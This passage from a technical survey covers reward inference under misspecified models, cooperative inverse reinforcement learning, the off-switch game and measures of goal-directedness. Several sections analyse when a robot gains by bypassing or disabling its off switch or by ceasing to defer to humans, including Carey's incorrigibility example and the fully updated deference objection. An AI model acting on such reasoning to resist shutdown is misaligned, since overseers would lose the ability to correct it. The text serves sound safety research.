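Developers can get this kind of evidence about an artificial system more easily than anyone can about a person. If a simulated mouse contains a map, a positive number attached to the cheese and a procedure that searches for the highest total, it is very unlikely to be trying to avoid the cheese and failing. Training records also help. They can't rule out that the system learned a goal that merely coincided with the reward during training, as in CoinRun, but training on a reward is very unlikely to produce a system that pursues the opposite and always fails.

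### What each behavioural model tolerates

Researchers usually choose a behavioural model and hope it is close enough, and Skalse and Abate work out when it is. Suppose the observer assumes one model while the agent follows another. The observer finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed model. The assumed model is close enough if this reward is always equivalent to the agent's real one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

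| Assumed model | Right about the optimal policies | Right about the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | If the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition known | If the agent follows this model, with any α |
| Optimal | Only if the agent follows the assumed model exactly | Not even then, except in trivial cases |

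The Boltzmann model is the most tolerant of mistakes. Suppose a mouse goes right 60% of the time in every cell, regardless of the stakes. An observer who assumes β = 5 infers that a step left loses 0.08 in each cell. "Always right" is still the best policy under the inferred reward, but a step left actually loses 0.81 in cell 1 and only 0.19 in cell 3, so the inferred reward ranks some imperfect policies wrongly. For a mouse starting in cell 1, erring 10% of the time in cell 1 alone has an expected loss of 0.081, which is worse than the 0.061 from erring 30% of the time in cell 3 alone. Under the inferred reward, these losses are 0.008 and 0.026, which reverses the order.

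An observer who assumes that this mouse acts optimally would wrongly conclude that it wants nothing, because it sometimes takes each action in every cell, and so both actions would have to be optimal everywhere. An observer can also go wrong by mistaking one of the two noisy models for the other. If an observer who assumed the Boltzmann model saw the maximum causal entropy mouse go right from cell 3 only half the time, they would conclude that the mouse finds walking away from the cheese as good as eating it.

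### Wrong discount factors and false beliefs

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, however small the error. Skalse and Abate prove this for every model that potential shaping or S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, except in environments where the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. They also report that even mild errors of this kind can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

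Suppose the mouse in the corridor is Boltzmann-rational, with β = 5, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the cheese. The observer knows β, and knows that only the two ends can be rewarding, but thinks that the discount factor is 0.95. A more patient mouse would lose less by delaying the cheese, so to explain why this one goes right 72% of the time in cell 3, the observer has to infer a reward of 1.95 for the cheese. With a reward that large, a mouse in cell 1 should almost never go left. To explain why this one does so 2% of the time, the observer has to infer a reward of 0.95 for the empty cell 0, about half the reward for the cheese. The fit looks excellent, since these rewards predict that the mouse goes right 71% of the time in cell 2, close to the true 70%.

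A robot trained on the inferred reward would still walk to the cheese in this corridor, but in a much longer one it might walk into the empty cell instead.

An agent's false beliefs have the same effect as wrong transition probabilities, because the agent plans for a world that differs from the one the observer has in mind. In one of Evans and colleagues' puzzles, a noodle shop is closed and the walker may not know it. An observer who assumes that the walker knows must find some other reason for a route that leads past the noodle shop and ends at the café.

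Small deviations in the policy itself can also matter, especially when the agent cares little about the outcome. In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, all agents' policies become alike as their rewards shrink towards 0. If the cheese were worth only 0.01, the Boltzmann mouse would go right 51% of the time in cell 1 and just over 50% in the other two. A shift of two percentage points or less in each cell would make it look like a mouse that prefers to go left. The same shift would hardly matter for the original mouse, whose preferences are much clearer.

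### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a less pessimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first prove that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small difference between the agent and the assumed model can produce a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the maximum possible. But the proof constructs an agent that deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the observer's data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

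Their positive theorem requires that a single reward fits the data best and that the policies are strongly log-concave. Roughly, this second condition means that once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase never makes it more attractive again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the policy

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The error in the policy is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much less probable the assumed model makes the agent's actions than they really are. A better model of the agent therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward. For a wrong discount factor, the error in the policy is at most

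2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors.

This limit can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, it is 40. For comparison, a model that gives a probability of 1% to something the agent always does has an error of 4.6. Skalse and Abate also object that the distance between two lists of reward parameters is a poor guide to whether the rewards lead to similar behaviour, that most real problems have no single best-fitting reward, and that it is unclear how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task where it fails.

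Their experiments were encouraging, though. In small gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated demonstrators who were impatient, overestimated their control or were still learning. They found that small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation.

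In these experiments the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. This probably explains much of the contrast with the corridor. If the observer there had known that only the cheese could be rewarding, the wrong discount factor would have changed only its estimate of the cheese's value. But the observer also had to estimate the value of cell 0, and the wrong discount factor could make that estimate wrong.

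### Experiments with simulated biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared a range of biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Changing the transition probabilities makes an agent too optimistic or makes it overestimate its control, changing the rewards makes it dread losses, and changing the discounting makes it short-sighted. They simulated these agents, since nobody knows a real person's true reward, and measured how much probability a Bayesian observer assigned to the correct reward. Their simplest test used environments with ten states and two actions, and 64 possible rewards.

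When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rationality, it often did much worse than with the correct model, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its original probabilities. For example, one short-sighted agent walked to a small reward because it could not see a larger one further away, and the Boltzmann observer concluded that the two rewards were nearly equal. In many cases, the observer did better by assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also gave better results than assuming random error.

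More surprisingly, biased agents can reveal more about their rewards than rational ones, if the observer knows the bias. Every bias had this effect at some setting, except the one modelled on prospect theory, which exaggerates losses. The driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much they rewarded speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged normally under some rewards but swerved off the road to overtake when the reward for speed was high enough. The observer's average log loss, which measures how little probability it gave to the correct reward, was 0.690 for the short-sighted driver and 1.383 for the far-sighted one, close to the 1.386 it would have got by guessing among the four rewards.

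Rewards that would not affect a rational agent's behavior can thus visibly affect a biased agent's, just as an observer can infer from the Boltzmann mouse's mistakes how much it values the cheese. This advantage for inference depends on knowing the bias precisely, which was easy here because Chan and colleagues had programmed it.

### Learning the biases from data

An observer who doesn't know an agent's bias could try to learn its planner as well as its reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Their motivating example is a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer with the wrong model of the student's bias might infer that the student loves late nights.

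Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning the planner without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way on similar maps, and tried two additional assumptions. One was that the observer knows the true reward in some tasks and can learn the planner from those tasks. The other was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so the network first learns to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

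They tested 12 simulated demonstrators on maps of 14 by 14 squares. One was optimal, five were biased, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an ideal planner earned using the inferred reward, averaged over all 12 demonstrators.

| What the observer did | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
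| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, from an untrained network | 2.6% |

Learning the bias therefore helped, but the network was only an approximate planner. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. The exact algorithm also recovered at least 96% for four of the five noiseless biased demonstrators, even though it did not account for their biases. It did much worse with some noisy demonstrators, recovering 8.7% for the Boltzmann-rational one. Shah and colleagues concluded that, until neural networks plan better, observers will need to combine learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

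The network that started untrained illustrates the impossibility theorem. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrators' moves after the walls had changed. For the optimal demonstrator, this network predicted 72% of moves correctly, more than any other method, while the network that started near optimal predicted 64%. Yet the rewards inferred by the network that started untrained were almost useless for determining what the demonstrator wanted.

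## Agents that are uncertain about their own objective

A robot that infers the wrong reward can do harm by acting on it, while an observer who makes the same mistake only holds a false belief. The robots that pushed against a wall or paced beside the cheese each maximized a single inferred reward as if it were certain to be right. A machine could instead stay uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence of it.

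### One reward, two players

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this arrangement as a game between a human and a robot. The game, known as CIRL, extends a Markov decision process in four ways:

- The human and the robot each have their own actions, and the next state depends on both.
- The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ.
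- The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ, and the human knows these probabilities.
- At each step, both players see the state and each other's actions. Both aim to maximize the same reward, but the robot doesn't see how much reward they receive.

An ordinary reinforcement learner has a fixed reward, so a person who tries to stop it is only an obstacle to getting that reward. A robot that inferred a person's reward and adopted it as its own would try to get coffee for itself after watching someone make coffee every morning. The robot in a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game also has a fixed objective, to maximize the human's reward, but it has to learn what that reward is. From the same observations, it would learn to bring the person coffee.

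Because θ is a hidden part of the state, finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

A robot may learn too little from watching a person who acts as if alone. Suppose half the guests like only tea and the other half like tea and coffee equally. Guests in the first group always take tea, and those in the second take it half the time. When a guest takes tea, the probability that she likes only tea rises from one half to only two thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that a single optimal action cannot make the robot certain of a goal if every action that is optimal for that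 goal is also optimal for another.

In a CIRL game, the human has a reason to teach the robot what she values. In one example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. So an observer who assumes that people choose demonstrations only for their immediate value will misinterpret people who are trying to be helpful.

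### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown because, in Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. The robot in the paper can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

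Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot has only the probabilities.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than acting because the human prevents an expected loss of 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

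If the human makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.3 × 20 × q = 7 − 13q

Waiting beats acting only while q is below 6/13, or about 46%. At q = 0.5, the human's decision is a coin toss, and waiting is worth only 0.5. The robot defers because the human's decision carries information about the action, so a switch that tripped at random would give it no reason to wait. People may also err less often when more is at stake. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 0.2 would block the good action 12% of the time but allow the bad one only 2% of the time, which makes waiting worth about 6.1.

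A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting. It expects 10 if it acts and 10(1 − q) if it waits, so any chance of human error is a reason to bypass the switch. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly certain would behave the same way. Making every robot extremely uncertain would not solve this, because the robots would then choose badly. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

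### A written reward as evidence

Most designers write a reward instead of demonstrating what they want, and they write it with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

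P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in that environment)

The return is what a robot gets by following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes's rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. The written reward provides no information about features that were missing from the designer's environment, so the robot stays as uncertain about them as it was at the start.

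Suppose a designer had a dry corridor in mind when she wrote a reward of 1 for cheese and 0 for everything else. Her robot starts in cell 2 of a corridor with cheese at both ends and a puddle in cell 3. Under the written reward, both directions are worth 0.9. But that reward would have worked equally well in the dry corridor whether she disliked puddles, liked them or didn't care, so the robot considers rewards of −1, 0 and 1 for entering the puddle equally likely. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximized expected reward would still value both directions equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the likely rewards. Going right is then worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so the robot goes left.

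Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in grids of grass and dirt where lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward. A robot that took the reward literally often crossed the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when it had no sensor for lava. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as one of the familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Asking the designer would be better, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be essential.

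### A wrong prior or a wrong model of the human

These designs work only if the robot's starting beliefs are sound. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by adding a first move in which Nature draws the value of the action from a distribution that both players know. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that errors in the robot's model of the reward can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

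In Carey's game, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the machine calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ. Since this is always at least 2, the machine takes the risky option whatever the human says. It therefore gets −50 in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value and brings the total to about −1, even with perfect advice. Adding an off switch that the machine can choose to obey doesn't change this, because the faulty machine is certain that switching off is a mistake.

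A hard-wired switch helps because the human can order the safe option and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But the disaster returns if the machine can avoid the states where the switch works. Rewarding shutdown doesn't solve this. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed machine switch itself off, while a machine whose reward only makes up for what it would lose still avoids the switch if doing so brings a slight gain. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, and a machine with no incentive to remove it even if the rest of its program is wrong. Carey thinks this is feasible within the CIRL framework, so the objection is to relying on uncertainty alone.

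A robot with a wrong model of the human can also stop deferring to her. If the human in the off-switch game errs 5% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 6.35. A robot that believes she errs half the time values waiting at only 0.5, which is less than the value of acting at once, so it acts. More observation may not correct the robot's model, because it cannot distinguish a person's goals from her biases by her behaviour alone.

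### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Even a robot with good starting beliefs has less reason to defer as it learns. Suppose new evidence raises the probability that the action is worth +10 from 0.7 to 0.99. Acting is now worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1q, so the robot waits only if the human errs less than 2% of the time. The robot might also learn the action's value from a source other than the human's decision. If it could disable the switch and then learn the value before deciding, its expected payoff in the original game would be 7, compared with 7 − 13q for waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give the robot an incentive to disable the switch.

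The problem of fully updated deference is an objection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, raised to the approach of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask about colours, but not to abandon the plan.

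Defenders can reply that a machine that has correctly learned what people want overrides only their mistakes, and that nobody should expect it to ignore what it has learned. That is true of a machine that has learned correctly, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where the learning has gone wrong. A machine that has settled on the wrong reward may be just as confident as one that has settled on the right one, so uncertainty protects people only while it covers what the machine is wrong about.

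### Private information

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

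| Her version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is then to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She then knows that a request means modern code, and the average rises to 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational human, even though both players want the same thing.

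If the human sees everything the assistant sees, or the assistant can tell her all of it, the assistant has an optimal policy of always deferring to her. Smaller improvements in what she sees or what the assistant can tell her can make it defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the human more detail about her own version raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant stops deferring to her on one of the two types of code. Garber and colleagues also construct games where letting the assistant send one more message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

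Garber and colleagues argue that people may have reason to object to these policies, even though the policies maximize the shared payoff, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, including things that no reward can express. They don't know how often such games arise in practice. Their model also has only one round and assumes there is no penalty for asking the human.

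### Assistance games at scale

Researchers now call this family of problems assistance games. For years they could solve only tiny ones, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve these games exactly by using the fact that the human has full information. The method also works for humans who aren't perfectly rational.

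In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger problem based on the video game Minecraft. A human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with the model-free method PPO. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best of several PPO variants built only 7% of the house. Some of these variants rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might then gain by stopping the human from building.

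AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts the human's next action. The search uses both predictions to estimate the results of the assistant's actions. With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from about 200 to 158.

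The assistant also needed a realistic simulated human to train with. Simulated humans trained only to maximize reward built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions poorly. Those that only imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with search. The table compares assistants paired with this simulated human.

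| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's actions | 240 | 2% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

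The comparison is somewhat biased towards AssistanceZero, because the imitator had recordings of only nine sessions with an expert assistant, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback. The results show that an assistance game can be solvable even when the assistant is uncertain about an enormous number of goals. They don't resolve the objections about shutdown, since the assistant trained on houses much like those in the test and had no off switch to disable.

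Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain by asking questions, and fooling the simulated user wouldn't help, because the judge would have access to the real task. But the assistant's training reward would be the judge's verdict, so training could still reinforce behavior that the judge wrongly approved.

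## Measuring how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed system has a goal. Given the record of a mouse that steps right out of habit, it still returns a reward, probably one for the cheese. It does not test how well a goal describes the system. Some researchers have tried to measure this numerically, building on Daniel Dennett's test of whether treating a system as having goals helps to predict what it does.

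### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, called stances, that someone might use to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, they would use the laws of nature to trace what happens inside the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, they would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks down, but the best chess programs in 1971 were already too complex for this, even for their own designers. Their best hope is the intentional stance, in which they assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, work out the most rational move, and expect the computer to make it.

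The same person can take the intentional stance when she plays against the computer, the design stance when she improves it and the physical stance when she repairs it. For Dennett the choice is practical, and a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it. He thinks it is misplaced to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, because the predictions are the same whatever people call its stored information and goals. The intentional stance also works for animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without knowing how it was trained. But the predictions fail if the system is badly designed, or if the observer is wrong about its goals or information.

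*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the stances on three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing program, in this case AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. So the intentional stance can be useful even for a system that only reacts.

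### Every policy maximizes something

An observer can always find a goal that fits a system's behaviour, even if it is only a reward for each action that the system's policy takes. Abel and colleagues point out that even a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. According to this triviality objection, if fitting some goal were enough for agency, everything would be an agent.

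In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider an observer who attributes to a system both a goal and beliefs about its environment. The system is optimal if its behaviour makes success as probable as possible given those beliefs. They prove that every system is optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs, and that for every deterministic system, some combination makes its behaviour the only optimal one. The proof of the second result attributes to the system the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. For example, a mouse that always goes right would be assigned the belief that it cannot succeed if it ever steps left.

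So no behaviour can rule out that a system is an agent in this sense. McGregor and colleagues present this result as a challenge to any test of agency based on behaviour, including the one by Orseau and colleagues. McGregor and colleagues also suspect that such a belief will rarely if ever help to explain a real agent, and acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another.

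One way to rank goal attributions is by the variety of behaviour each goal unifies. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensations. A physiological account would not show what these behaviours have in common, but the goal of getting food does. By this standard a thermostat hardly needs a goal, since it always responds to the same thing in the same way. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead checks whether a system's internal states are consistent with its having beliefs about a hidden world and acting optimally on them. The two measures described next use only behaviour, and avoid trivial attributions by penalizing complicated goals or limiting what a goal may be about.

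### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a device directly, by a rule that links its outputs to its inputs and its past. They describe an agent by a utility function, from which its actions follow once the environment is known. The observer gives every possible device a weight and averages their predictions, then does the same for agents. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

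P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent and M_device are the probabilities that the two averages assign to the observed actions.

Suppose a mouse is either a device that steps right 90% of the time wherever the cheese is, or an agent that steps towards the cheese 90% of the time. While the cheese is at cell 4, every step is equally probable under both hypotheses, so an observer who starts at 50% stays there. If the cheese moves to cell 0 and the mouse steps left from cell 2 and again from cell 1, those two steps have a probability of 0.9² = 0.81 if the mouse is an agent and 0.1² = 0.01 if it is a device. The probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 99%.

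When an observer considers all possible devices and goals, the comparison between them depends on the weight given to each. Orseau and colleagues propose a simplicity prior, which gives a weight of 2^(−ℓ) to a device or goal whose shortest program is ℓ bits long. However, a device's program may itself contain a planner and a goal. Any agent is then also a device, whose description is longer only by the length of the planner, so the agent description can never outperform the device description by more than a fixed amount. To avoid this, the observer can also penalize devices for computation time, which lowers the weight of a device that plans.

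This correction creates the opposite problem, because planning no longer counts against the agent explanation and even a simple reflex could look like an agent with an odd goal. To prevent this, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of the utility function twice. Suppose a habit takes 20 bits to describe, and so does a utility function that only rewards acting on the habit. If computing time is ignored, the device has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and the agent 2⁻⁴⁰, so the device is about a million times more probable. If a 5-bit goal such as "reach the cheese" explained the same behaviour, the agent would have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and be about a thousand times more probable than the device.

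So an observer can still copy a reward from a policy, but that reward scores worse than the policy itself. This answers the triviality objection, though the answer depends on the size of the length penalty. If the observer counted the goal's length five times, even the 5-bit goal would score worse than the habit, by 32 to 1. The lengths also depend on the programming language, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity.

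The experiments in *Agents and Devices* don't use these weights. An experimenter moves a triangle through a gridworld that contains walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible device's move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Each possible agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and takes the best route to it, apart from mistakes, which it makes at a rate the observer doesn't know. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the whole path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

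| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The triangle that goes straight to a balloon is therefore about 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device. The triangle that takes nearly twice as long as necessary is almost 100,000 times as likely to be an agent, because its balloon is so hard to reach that even an inefficient route is strong evidence of agency.

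For the path with two balloons, the observer has to allow for changes of goal, as people do when they judge where someone is heading. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent changes its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If the goal never changes, this allowance adds at most log(t + 1) to the agent's figure, or about 4.6 after 100 steps. Without it, the agent's figure for the path is 92.1 instead of 30.3, and the triangle looks like a device, because much of its route is a bad way to reach either balloon. Each change of goal also adds to the figure, so the observer can't explain just any path by constant changes of goal.

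One weakness of the experiment is that the observer never tests whether the wall-following triangle's goal is to avoid walls, because the only goals available are the four balloons. This small set of goals, rather than a preference for simplicity, prevents the agent description from fitting every path. The calculation also compares only two explanations, so the more probable one may still be poor. For the random path, it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but an observer who gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have a figure of 138.6, which is better than either description's.

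### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out the devices and measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than pure chance does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given policy π and utility function U, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find every expected utility that some policy could attain.
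2. For each of these, take the most random policy that attains it. Together these policies predict how an agent with this goal would behave at every level of competence.
3. Choose the one that best predicts the observed decisions, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives them.
4. Subtract the same total for an observer who thinks all options equally likely.

As a formula,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

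where the sum runs over the decisions d, s is what the system knows at each decision, n is the number of options, and π′ ranges over the policies from step 2. In a Markov decision process these are the policies of the maximum causal entropy model used in inverse reinforcement learning, with a rationality parameter β that can take any value, positive or negative.

In the main example, a mouse sees cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and makes one move. Cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. Its expected utility is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

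exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β))

and this equals 0.8 when β = log 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this model is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. An observer who guesses at random has log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that tosses a coin scores 0.

A computer can find the best β by adjusting it repeatedly. It raises β when the real mouse has a higher expected utility than the model mouse, and lowers β when the real mouse has a lower one. At β = 0, the model mouse moves at random and has an expected utility of 0, which is 0.6 below the real mouse's. With a step size of 1, β therefore rises to 0.6. The model's expected utility is then 0.54, so the remaining difference of 0.06 raises β to 0.66. Further steps bring it to log 2, about 0.69. When there are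 many decisions, the computer repeats soft value iteration for each new β. This search can't get stuck at a wrong value, because the accuracy of the prediction has a single peak as β changes.

MacDermott and colleagues read the score as evidence that a policy is directed at the goal rather than random. Each move by the 80% mouse multiplies the odds in favour of a goal-directed policy by about 1.21 on average, so twenty moves bring them to about 47 to 1. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, because more decisions give more evidence. It is 1.39 for two successive choices between two options. Scores from long and short tasks are therefore not comparable unless the observer allows for the difference in length.

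The units of the utility function make no difference, because a larger reward only leads to a smaller β. If β were fixed at 1, the moves of a perfect mouse would have an average log-probability of −0.13 if the cheese were worth +1 and missing it −1, but −0.018 if both numbers were doubled, even though the mouse behaved the same way. A system also cannot score above 0 for a goal that it has no way to affect.

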